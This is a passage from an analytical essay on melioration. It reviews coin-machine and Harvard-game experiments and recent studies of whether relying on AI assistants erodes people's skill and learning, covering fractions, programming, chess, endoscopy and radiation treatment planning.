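Experiment 1, with 64 subjects, loosely imitated the workaholic's situation. One hopper stood for work and the other for time at home, and too much work reduced the payoff from both. Subjects did fairly well overall and improved over the session, so a hidden later loss does not automatically lead people to meliorate. But they did worse when the same loss was spread over more choices. The maximization index averaged 0.81 with a window of 6 and 0.67 with a window of 20. Subjects also differed more from one another with the longer window, and quite a few divided their choices about evenly, which looks more like guessing than melioration.

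Experiment 2 imitated the choice between caviar and hamburger. Choosing the "caviar" hopper made its own coins less valuable but made the other hopper's coins slightly more valuable. Sixteen people played two sessions, one with each window. As the table shows, the long window led to much more melioration in the first session. In the second session the difference disappeared, with both groups near 0.5. People who had started with the short window did better with the long one than people who started with the long one. Perhaps they had learned to look for a later effect in the short-window session, where it was easier to find. But with only eight people in each group, this is weak evidence.

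Subjects meliorated more in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that this is because it is easier to notice that everything is getting worse than to weigh a falling payoff against a rising one. By this reasoning, a person would be more likely to notice the effects of lack of practice if both their AI-assisted and unaided work got worse than if only their unaided work did.

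In Experiment 4 the payoff was time, and the effect of the window was larger. Each choice took about five seconds, so a window of 3 covered about the last 15 seconds and a window of 10 about the last 50. With parallel payoffs, the melioration index is the share of choices that go to the tempting option. When people were earning coins, this share was 46% with the short window and 85% with the long one. The best strategy was never to take the faster coin, so even 46% is poor. Many subjects evidently failed to take full account of a consequence that occurred within about 15 seconds.

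### Payoffs in time and payoffs in money

Experiment 3 compared the two kinds of payoff, with a window of 10 for everyone. For 24 subjects, every coin was worth one cent and past choices affected how long it took to fall, but the tempting coin always fell two seconds faster. For the other 20, past choices affected the coin's value, but the tempting coin was always worth 0.3 cents more. People chose the tempting coin 78% of the time when it saved them time and 31% of the time when it paid them more.

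There are two likely reasons for this. A coin's value appears on the screen as a number, whereas people have to estimate a delay before they can compare it with anything. Saving time may also be more tempting than earning money, because subjects enjoy a shorter wait immediately but can spend the extra money only after the session.

The difference appeared only when the payoff lines were parallel. When they crossed, so that the tempting option's advantage shrank as people used it more, subjects chose about evenly in both versions. People can meliorate only if they can tell which option is currently better, which is difficult near the crossing point. Melioration seems to be strongest when the tempting option has a large and steady advantage, as an AI assistant that is always much faster would.

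Experiment 4 tested whether the subjects knew better but gave in to impatience. Each of its 64 subjects played one session in which they kept every coin that fell and another in which they lost a cent for each coin that fell. In the losing version, they wanted coins to fall as slowly as possible overall, so the right strategy was to keep choosing the faster coin, which slowed both hoppers. Impatience would have helped them here. Someone who compared only the two coins on offer would choose the slower one and lose money faster.

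With the window of 10, people in the losing version chose the slower coin about three quarters of the time. They did slightly better than in the earning version, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Herrnstein and colleagues take this as a hint that motivation played a small part. Most people switched which coin they preferred and made the same mistake in reverse. This result may be more telling, because it fits a failure to notice the later effect much better than an inability to wait.

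Practice had no consistent effect. In the first session of Experiment 3, subjects moved toward maximization if the payoff was coin value and toward melioration if it was time. The group whose payoff was time drifted into worse choices because they got better at telling which coin was faster.

### The Harvard game

Researchers now call this kind of task a Harvard game: the option that pays more at the moment lowers later payoffs from both. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, used a version with random rewards. Twelve students made 800 choices between two buttons in about 45 minutes, and each choice paid either two cents or nothing. They knew that they could win between about $5 and $11 depending on their choices, but they did not know the rule. If n is the number of times a player pressed the better long-run button in the last ten choices, the chances of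 a reward were

tempting button: 1/3 + (2/3) · (n/10)

better long-run button: (2/3) · (n/10)

Pressing the tempting button immediately raises the chance of a reward by a third, but lowers it by a fifteenth on each of the next ten choices. The total expected loss is two thirds of a reward, twice the gain. Someone who always pressed the button would earn $5.33 on average, compared with $10.67 for someone who never pressed it.

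The students earned $7.72 on average and pressed the better button 46% of the time. Seven of the twelve leaned significantly toward the tempting button and three toward the better one. Two improved noticeably, but the group as a whole did no better at the end than at the beginning.

Under the formulas above, a player who tossed a coin for every choice would earn $8.00. The students did slightly worse, even after 800 trials. But even the lowest earner, at $6.42, made well above what pure melioration would pay. This game therefore gives stronger evidence that people fail to maximize than that they meliorate consistently. Sims and colleagues also argue that many of the choices were reasonable given what the players had seen.

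The payoffs make the better strategy hard to discover, because a trial of ten choices makes the worse button look better whichever button the player started with. Suppose a player who has pressed only the tempting button tries the other one for ten choices in a row. She can expect 3 rewards during the trial, compared with 3.33 if she had changed nothing. The expected totals are equal after the eleventh choice, and switching yields more only after that. A player who has always pressed the better button and switches to the tempting one for ten choices can expect 7 rewards instead of 6.67.

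Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, tried to overcome this by showing people the longer-term results of their choices. Thirty students played the same game in three groups of ten. One group saw only the reward for each choice and their total so far. The other two also got a message after every ten choices, comparing the reward they could expect if they carried on as before with the reward from the optimal strategy. For one group the comparison covered the next 20 choices, and for the other it covered the rest of the session.

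| Extra feedback | Average earnings | Better button chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.27 | 38% |
| Next 20 choices | $7.81 | 46% |
| Rest of session | $8.18 | 55% |

The averages rose in the expected order, but the differences were not statistically significant, and at least half of each group leaned toward the tempting button overall. However, players within the groups were split. Three students in the last group found the better strategy within 80 choices and almost always kept to it. In general, players who had once maximized rarely went back. Players learned from the message that they could do better but not how, so they still had to discover the optimal strategy.

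In an earlier attempt, *Melioration Despite More Information* (2005), Neth, Sims and Gray gave players feedback every 10 or 100 choices on how much the optimal strategy would have earned them, but nobody maximized. Neth and colleagues later noted that one likely flaw was that melioration can still earn more than the optimal strategy over ten choices, as the arithmetic above shows.

To see how far back a player would have to look, they also built a simple learning program that credits each choice with the average reward over the next several choices. When the program counted only the immediate reward, it soon meliorated. It found the better button reliably only when it connected each reward with at least the four choices before the latest one. Even when it looked eight choices ahead, it needed more than 200 trials before 80% of simulated players found the best strategy, and about 10% never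 did. The students seem to have looked back much less far, since whether they stayed with a button or switched depended mostly on the last reward or two.

If memory is part of the difficulty, distraction should make people's choices worse. Sims and colleagues cite an experiment by Worthy, Otto and Maddox in which people who also had to do a memory task favored immediate rewards more. But memory is probably not the whole explanation. Sims and colleagues also cite studies in which impulsive people, and people recovering from drug addiction, chose the tempting option more often than other people did.

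Neth and colleagues describe a series of experiments by Tunney and Shanks in which people maximized when rewards varied in size but tended to meliorate when rewards of a fixed size came with varying probability. People can see at once that a reward is slightly smaller, but they can detect a slightly lower chance of a reward only over many choices. More recently, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, again found that people based their choices on recent feedback and made little use of their longer history.

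People sometimes start on the better strategy and then abandon it. In *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, Li, McClure and colleagues (2006) had subjects choose repeatedly between two buttons, A and B, and showed them the reward on a bar on the screen. The reward depended on the current choice and on the share of A among the last 20 choices. For the first 125 choices, the best policy was to press A about a third of the time, which is also where melioration leads, and the subjects did this. Then the payoffs changed without warning and the reward fell by about 60%. The best policy was now to press A every time, but this lowered the reward even further before raising it to its maximum. The subjects pressed A more often for a while, then went back to pressing it about a third of the time. Continuing would have meant accepting lower rewards for longer than they were willing to, with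 no assurance that the rewards would improve.

### Saving half a second

The buttons in these games have no meaning apart from their payoffs. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, studied something closer to ordinary computer use. They had 72 students program a simulated video recorder to record four television shows. Each show's start time, end time, day and channel were always available in a window below the recorder. One group could see this information the whole time. A second group had to click on a gray box to see each item. A third group had to memorize the details and pass a test on them before each attempt.

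Gray and Fu expected the students to take the quickest route to the information, even if it was less reliable. They estimated that looking at a visible item takes about half a second, uncovering a gray box takes 1 to 1.5 seconds, and recalling something half-remembered takes half a second to a second. They therefore expected the second group to rely on shaky memories to avoid a click.

On successful attempts, students with gray boxes uncovered an item only 1.3 times per show, although each show had four items to set. They almost never checked a setting just after entering it. Eye-tracking showed that eight other students, who could see everything, looked at the information about four times as often. Mistakes made more work for the students, because each had to keep programming a show until they got it right twice in a row. Those who had memorized the details needed significantly fewer attempts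 than either of the other groups. The group with gray boxes needed the most, but did not differ significantly from the group that could see everything. The extra second clearly made people look less often, but it is less certain that it also led to more failed attempts.

This experiment supports only part of the melioration account. It suggests that saving a tiny amount of effort can determine how people use a computer, probably without any deliberate decision, because deliberating would take longer than the click. But relying on memory for one setting didn't make the next setting harder, so no harm built up as it does in a Harvard game. The students also found it easier to use their own memory, although the information on the screen was more reliable. People's preference for the quicker method will therefore lead them toward a tool in some designs and away from it in others. Neth and colleagues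 give the example of novice typists, who prefer looking at the keys because touch typing is slower at first.

### From coins to email

The project manager's situation resembles the versions of the money machine in which people did worst. The assistant is much faster however much she has used it lately, and she feels the time saving immediately. Any loss of skill would be spread over months of email, whereas the longest window in these experiments was 20 choices. Nothing on her screen shows how long the message would have taken her without help.

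She is worse off than the subjects in one respect. They saw both payoffs fall within about a minute, whichever button they pressed, while she sees only an assistant that is as fast as ever and perhaps improving.

A window of several months would not necessarily produce correspondingly stronger melioration. Longer windows also made people's choices more scattered, and the subjects had no chance to go home and think about their choices, as the manager does. She can also learn from other people. Herrnstein and colleagues point out that we see other people's bad habits more clearly than our own, and that people pass on warnings about costs of this kind in proverbs. A subject alone with an unfamiliar machine has no such help, so the experiments may exaggerate how long people would ignore a loss in ordinary life.

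The stakes were also low. In Sims and colleagues' game, someone who made the wrong choice 800 times in a row would expect to lose $5.33. Most people would think harder about a skill their job depended on, although no single email puts the job at risk. The subjects also had no real skill to lose. In the Harvard game, ten good choices completely undid the damage, while a person who has stopped writing may need much longer to recover. Slower recovery would make the same mistake more harmful, but no more likely.

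The most important limitation is that the experimenters deliberately designed tasks in which choosing the better immediate payoff led to worse results overall. Neth and colleagues suggest that choosing what works best now may serve people well in most environments and fail only in unusual ones. If using AI gradually lowers people's later results, these experiments give good reason to expect that many users will overlook the decline, at least for a while. But experiments with coin machines can't show whether AI use has that effect.

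## Does AI help now at a cost to the user later?

Melioration explains overreliance on AI only if using AI brings an immediate gain and worsens the same person's later results. If later results stay the same, people who compare only current payoffs make no mistake, however much they delegate. If AI improves later results, for example by teaching its users well, ignoring later effects would lead people to use AI too little.

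After using AI, a person may perform worse without it because she has lost a skill, failed to acquire one she would have acquired without AI, or has the skill but makes less effort just after losing access. In Huang and Vishnoi's skill equation, the forgetting term represents lost skill and the practice term represents missed learning, but no term represents effort. Any of these three causes could produce a low test score, so how to interpret the score depends on how the study was set up.

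### Less effort after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while the control group worked alone throughout. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After roughly ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on the number of correct answers.

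The second trial repeated the first with better safeguards, and the third used reading comprehension questions. In all three, people given the AI did better than the control group while they had it. The table shows how they did on the final three problems without it.

| Trial | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
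| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying answers. Weak solvers therefore tended to be excluded from the control group but not from the AI group. The control group lost 26% of its members this way, and the AI group lost 3%. The second trial instead screened people with a pretest they took without AI, and exclusions were about equal in the two groups. The gap in solve rates was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first trial, but it was still statistically significant (p = 0.019).

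Skipped problems counted as wrong. In both fraction trials, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solve rates, so reduced effort may account for much of the effect, although the difference in skipping was not significant in the second trial. Liu and colleagues seem to go too far in treating skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability, because someone who finds fractions harder also has more reason to skip them.

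How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The participants who mainly asked for answers also scored 11 points lower than on their own pretest, while the control group's score hardly changed.

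Missed practice and reduced effort would be enough to explain this result, so participants probably didn't lose any skill at fractions in those ten minutes. The pretest problems each took one step, while two of the three final problems took more. The control group had just practiced multi-step problems, while those who asked the AI for answers had mostly watched it solve them. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with, even though their pretest scores were similar.

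Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working without AI feel harder. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, AI use could have an internality without reducing anyone's skill, because each use would make working without AI less appealing and using it again more appealing.

### Learning less

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.010). Since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the gap reflects skill that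 the AI group didn't acquire rather than skill it lost.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably helped them learn. Programmers also need to find errors when they check AI-written code, so being worse at it could harm their later work with AI as well as without it, as in the invented example.

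The immediate gain was less clear. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a significant difference. But they found the tasks easier, and all 26 of them finished both tasks, whereas four of the 26 programmers without AI did not finish the second. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Main way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
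|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked for explanations or asked about concepts learned at least as much, on average, as those without AI. Those who had AI write everything finished two and a half minutes faster than those who asked about concepts, but scored 26 points lower on the quiz. Melioration requires this kind of trade-off, although the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who had AI do their debugging were the slowest and learned the least. An immediate gain in speed can't explain their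 choice, though they may have found it less effort.

The programmers who used AI may have been partly aware that they learned less, because those without AI rated their own learning higher. But nobody experienced both conditions, so programmers in the AI group had no direct way to tell how much more they could have learned without it.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the immediate cost of getting help. They had 124 people solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first, then spent 20 minutes in one of three conditions, then worked alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could pay from their bonus to have a simulated AI reveal where an object belonged, for 1.5 cents in one group and 2.7 cents in the other. People asked for help 6.7 times on average at the lower price and 3.3 times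 at the higher price.

All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, so any harm from the AI was again slower learning rather than lost skill. Their rate rose by 1.95 objects a minute without AI, 1.66 with the more expensive AI and 1.32 with the cheaper AI. The melioration account would predict this order, because cheaper help leads to more use, and more use leads to less learning. However, the evidence is weak, because the difference in requests between the two AI groups and the difference in improvement between the cheaper AI and no AI reached only p < 0.10 in one-sided tests. There was a clearer difference in speed by the end, when the groups were equally accurate but people who had been given the cheaper AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI.

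Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final unaided performance from their performance in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who had not. Someone who judges her own ability by her AI-assisted results could overestimate it in the same way, and then she would have no reason to think she needed more practice.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. A standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on later exams without AI by 17%. A tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. In this trial, therefore, the loss came from the way students got help and not simply from using AI.

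Yao's own study covers a much longer period, but it is not an experiment. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so the study relies on a pattern in practice records as a sign of AI use: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. Most users in the sample had not reached either of two elite contests that ban AI. Among these users, those who showed the pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant association among users who had reached the elite contests.

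The association reversed among finalists in the International Collegiate Programming Contest who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared. Those whose practice shifted more toward the pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds are held without AI, so they eliminate people who let AI do the practice for them and leave those who use it to practice more effectively.

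This explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. Solving more problems on the first attempt can also be a sign of skill, and the shift in practice habits didn't coincide closely with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so ratings there are an imperfect measure of what someone can do without AI. Even if Yao's interpretation is right, smaller rating gains mean that people learned more slowly than their peers, not that they lost skill.

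### Do experienced people lose skill?

The project manager could already write email before she had an AI assistant, so experiments on learning apply to her only indirectly. Evidence on people who already had a skill before they used AI comes mainly from endoscopists, doctors who search the colon with a camera for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI systems help them by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

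The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. If AI caused the drop, the doctors lost skill or made less effort, since they already knew how to find adenomas. But nobody assigned AI at random, so the patients who had colonoscopies without it may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for some unrelated reason.

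A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
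|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors immediately, with no detectable harm later. Their final rate looks higher than their first mainly because doctors with high detection rates did more of the final procedures. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 1.03 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That interval is consistent with a moderate change in either direction, and three of the seven doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The trial also had no group that never used AI, so we can't tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

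For the experienced doctors, the odds afterward were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, 0.69, lies outside this interval, but the two intervals overlap, since the Polish one runs from 0.53 to 0.89. The two studies also counted different kinds of polyps. Perhaps more importantly, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. If AI didn't help them, they had little reason to depend on it, so their results are weak evidence of what happens to skilled people who benefit a lot from it.

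### When AI improves later performance

Some studies have found that people who have used AI later work better without it than people who haven't. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practicing patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some junior lawyers and replacing it for others.

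Yao also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a call center that gave its workers an AI assistant. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before getting it, presumably because they had learned from its suggestions. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection performed better on quality measures in their later independent work. This study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so it is weak evidence.

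These results correspond to the variant of Huang and Vishnoi's model in which people learn from the AI's output. If someone learns more from seeing good work than she loses by practicing less, the internality is positive and a meliorating user delegates too little. The results for patent lawyers suggest that this may be more likely for people who already know enough to judge what the AI produces. But inexperienced people sometimes benefit too, so experience alone doesn't determine who benefits.

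In other studies, the benefit ended when the AI was gone. Shen and Tamkin mention an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science with AI but couldn't keep up their performance without it. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Karny and colleagues found an immediate benefit from AI but detected neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting learning. Losing the advantage along with the tool is not in itself an internality. It becomes a melioration problem only if the person would otherwise have learned something, or if she is now worse at the task than when she started.

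### Does the cost build up?

In the models, the harm from delegating tasks accumulates. Liu and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they tested people after only a single session and within minutes of removing the AI. They say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether daily use strengthens them. Shen and Tamkin also gave their quiz right after the task, and Anthropic's account of the study leaves open whether the scores predict longer-term skill.

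*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 67 people three times over four weeks. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and finally judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

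The study can partly separate a lasting effect from a temporary one because people worked alone both before and after the chatbot discussion. A lasting loss of skill should remain at the start of the next session, two weeks later, while a temporary drop in effort should appear mainly right after the discussion.

| Unaided accuracy | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session | −6.8 points (not significant) |
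| Just after using the chatbot | −15.3 points (p < 0.001) |

People clearly did not learn to recognize fake news on their own. They may also have lost skill they already had, but this is uncertain because the confidence interval for the change in accuracy at the start of a session runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy fell more just after the discussions, which suggests a temporary effect. Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependency or fatigue as possible causes and conclude that people recovered somewhat between sessions.

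However, accuracy after the discussions kept falling from one session to the next, whereas a temporary effect of constant size would have lowered it equally in every session. Repeated use may have made the temporary effect stronger, or people may have become bored with the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that no comparison group did the same sessions without AI, which makes it hard to say what caused the decline. The decline is also small in absolute terms, since 15 points on four new items per session is about 0.6 of an item per person.

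The Norwegian trial is a better test of whether skilled people suffer a lasting loss, because most of the doctors did many procedures after they stopped using AI. It found no such loss, but the experienced doctors hadn't gained anything from AI. The Polish study compares only two periods, so it can't show whether detection would have kept falling or recovered. Yao found the largest difference between ordinary and elite users among those who had started after AI tools appeared. Harm that builds up with exposure could explain this, but these users may also differ from earlier ones in other ways. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting shortfall. This suggests that missed learning can persist, though not that it grows with each use.

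Missed practice does add up in the sense that a programmer who delegates ten tasks that would each have taught her something has missed ten lessons. How much this matters depends on how quickly she could catch up. She could probably make up 35 minutes of missed practice with Trio in an afternoon, but years of missed debugging would take much longer. She also has to notice that she needs to catch up, and she may not be able to tell from her AI-assisted results.

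Reduced effort could work differently. If it wears off within an hour, it resembles the laboratory games with a short averaging window, in which people tended to choose better. But someone who uses an assistant all day may never go without it long enough to recover, or to discover that the work then feels easier. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question is hard to settle with existing data. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not at the scale on which people now use AI. Usage records cover that scale but don't show what users can do without AI. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning people different amounts of AI use over several months and testing them repeatedly without AI, at least a day after they last used it. If the harm accumulates, heavier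 users should fall further behind with each test. If the harm is only a brief drop in effort, a day's break should remove most of it.

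## Does reliance on AI grow step by step?

Melioration requires both a later loss and a person who delegates more and more because each delegated task benefits her immediately. A rise in the number of AI users, or in how much each user delegates over time, doesn't by itself support melioration, because either could happen for many other reasons.

Adoption figures don't show whether each person's reliance on AI grows step by step. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people's views of a chatbot change over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily. These shares would rise if many people took up daily use, even if they never delegated more than they did at first, and would stay flat if nobody new started but every daily user delegated a little more each month. To test for melioration, a researcher has to follow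 the same person through a series of choices.

### A button that shows the best move

The best evidence that individuals rely more on AI over time comes from chess. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week training experiment, which they describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. About half were 18 or younger. Participants practiced at home in addition to their usual coaching and received $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

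The students all played against a chess engine set to their own level. In important positions, the program alerted them that there was an optimal move but didn't reveal it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the move or showed them what they had missed. The experimenters randomly divided the students into two groups. According to Poulidis in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the only difference was that one group had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

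After 12 weeks, students with the button had improved by 30% and students without it by 64%. The gap remained in tests some weeks later. Students with the button got more help and also practiced less, playing 24% fewer training games. The harm came from requests in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Asking for help with trivial or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. The internality of a click therefore depended on how hard the position was for the student.

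Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that chess students who could press a button for AI help used it about five times per game in the first week. By week 12, they used it about 11 times per game, or once every three to four moves. Better AI can't explain the increase, because Hamsa Bastani says the researchers chose chess partly to have a tool that stays the same during a long study, unlike chatbots.

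Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. First, the figures are averages per game, so they could have risen because students who rarely clicked played less as the weeks went by. Coaches' reminders and payments make this less of a worry than it would be among ordinary customers. Second, the program may have estimated students' levels from games they played with help. Students who clicked often would then have faced stronger opponents and needed more help.

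### Students who knew better

The students' use of the button rose even though they knew they were relying on it too much. They said so in surveys and interviews, and one remarked, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

This is evidence against the idea that people overrely on AI only because they don't notice the harm. If that were the only reason, students who hadn't noticed the harm would not have complained, and those who had noticed would have cut back. The coin experiments support the idea, since most people in them made the same mistake even when impatience would have helped them. But those subjects had to discover a hidden rule in an unfamiliar machine, whereas any club player knows that looking up moves is poor practice.

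The two other conditions from the manager's case remain. A student may have thought that one more click wouldn't matter, or may have known that the total was too high and given in because the position in front of him was hard. Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies from which you plan to take only one. When asked what training they would like in future, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. Glessmer takes this as a wish to avoid the temptation, and it may be. But "no tips" would also have removed the automatic alerts, and many students said that clicking made training less rewarding, so some may simply not have enjoyed it.

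The students may also have known that the button was harmful without knowing how harmful it was. None of them could see how much they would have improved without it, and few can have guessed that it was halving their progress. Interviews after the training don't show what they believed in week three. So partial ignorance may still have contributed. The students evidently gave later effects too little weight (μ), and lack of awareness was at most part of the reason.

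The experiment is less informative about whether use grew because of immediate benefits. Clicking helped at first, since students with the button played better in training games than those without it, and a leaderboard rewarded good results. But the students without it eventually caught up, while requests for help kept rising. The learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model delegates less as her own play improves relative to the AI's, whereas these students asked for more help as they got better. To find out what drove them, the experimenters would have had to vary how much a click helped, but they kept that constant.

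### Heavy and light users

Some people may rely heavily on AI from the beginning and others hardly at all. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied such differences in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, using the same kind of ordering puzzle as the experiment on the price of help. The 132 participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In two of the conditions, they could ask a simulated AI for one hint per puzzle. A solved puzzle earned one point, or 0.8 points if they had used a hint. The hint gave the position of one of the six objects in one condition and three in the other, and it was always correct.

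Of the 90 people who could ask for hints, 30 never did, 36 light users asked on up to 40% of the puzzles, and 24 heavy users asked on more. Wu and colleagues matched each user with someone who had asked for no hints and had started out about equally good. When the heavy users and their matches worked alone again, the heavy users placed 4.15 objects correctly per puzzle and took 116 seconds, while their matches placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. The light users were no slower than their matches and slightly more accurate (4.95 against 4.61, p = 0.08).

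The study matched participants on initial performance but not on, for example, motivation, so heavy use may reflect weaker effort as well as cause weaker learning. The study also had only one session, so it can't show whether anyone's use grows from week to week.

In the group with three-object hints, people who had started below the median asked for hints on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for those above it. The melioration rule predicts this, because the AI outperforms weaker solvers by a wider margin. However, while the hints were available, they didn't clearly improve the weaker solvers' results. In the other group, people asked for one-object hints on 22% of puzzles, although these didn't improve the group's results either. Perhaps the hints saved effort, which the score doesn't measure. A person who cares about effort can follow her immediate payoffs closely and still appear not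 to if the researcher measures accuracy.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) makes a stronger case for fixed differences between people. In one condition, participants were told to rely on an assistant as much as possible, but most still wrote to it rarely, and some wrote far more than others. The paper concludes that reliance is a fairly stable personal tendency, which instructions can nudge but not override. Yet participants in this condition also made the fewest clicks and visited the fewest pages, because the assistant did much of the task in response to a few requests. A count of messages would have missed most of that delegation. A stable tendency can't be the whole explanation, since the chess students' use doubled, but it could produce much of the difference between users.

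### A year of treatment planning

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists through their first 12 months using a system that proposes radiation treatment plans. Staff at five sites could accept a plan or adjust it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 working sessions in which staff thought aloud. The 42 participants were radiation oncologists, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who draw up the plans.

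The system made planning 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. Within months, some staff were doing less by hand. One dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans now often stopped at one or two, because the system was fast and its plan was decent. "It's so tempting to just accept!" she said. No errors followed, so the hospital's figures gave her no reason to go back to drawing up more plans.

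By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the system. In an informal exercise, a couple of staff made a plan from scratch, and it took them longer than it once had. One dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the system. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to the workaholic's trap, in which a habit strengthens itself by making the alternative worse.

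But her caseload may matter as much as her skill. Faster planning allowed the hospital to treat more patients, so returning to manual work would have been harder even for someone who had lost no skill. Part of the pressure to delegate also came from the employer. When a physicist argued for time to practice by hand, an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell now that they were 15% faster.

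Staff tended to accept the system's plans in routine cases and question them in complex ones, as one would expect of people who notice how well it does on the case at hand. A few noticed the change in themselves and made rules to counter it. One participant drew up at least one plan a week without AI, and another did a review without it whenever he had approved three cases in a row without checking.

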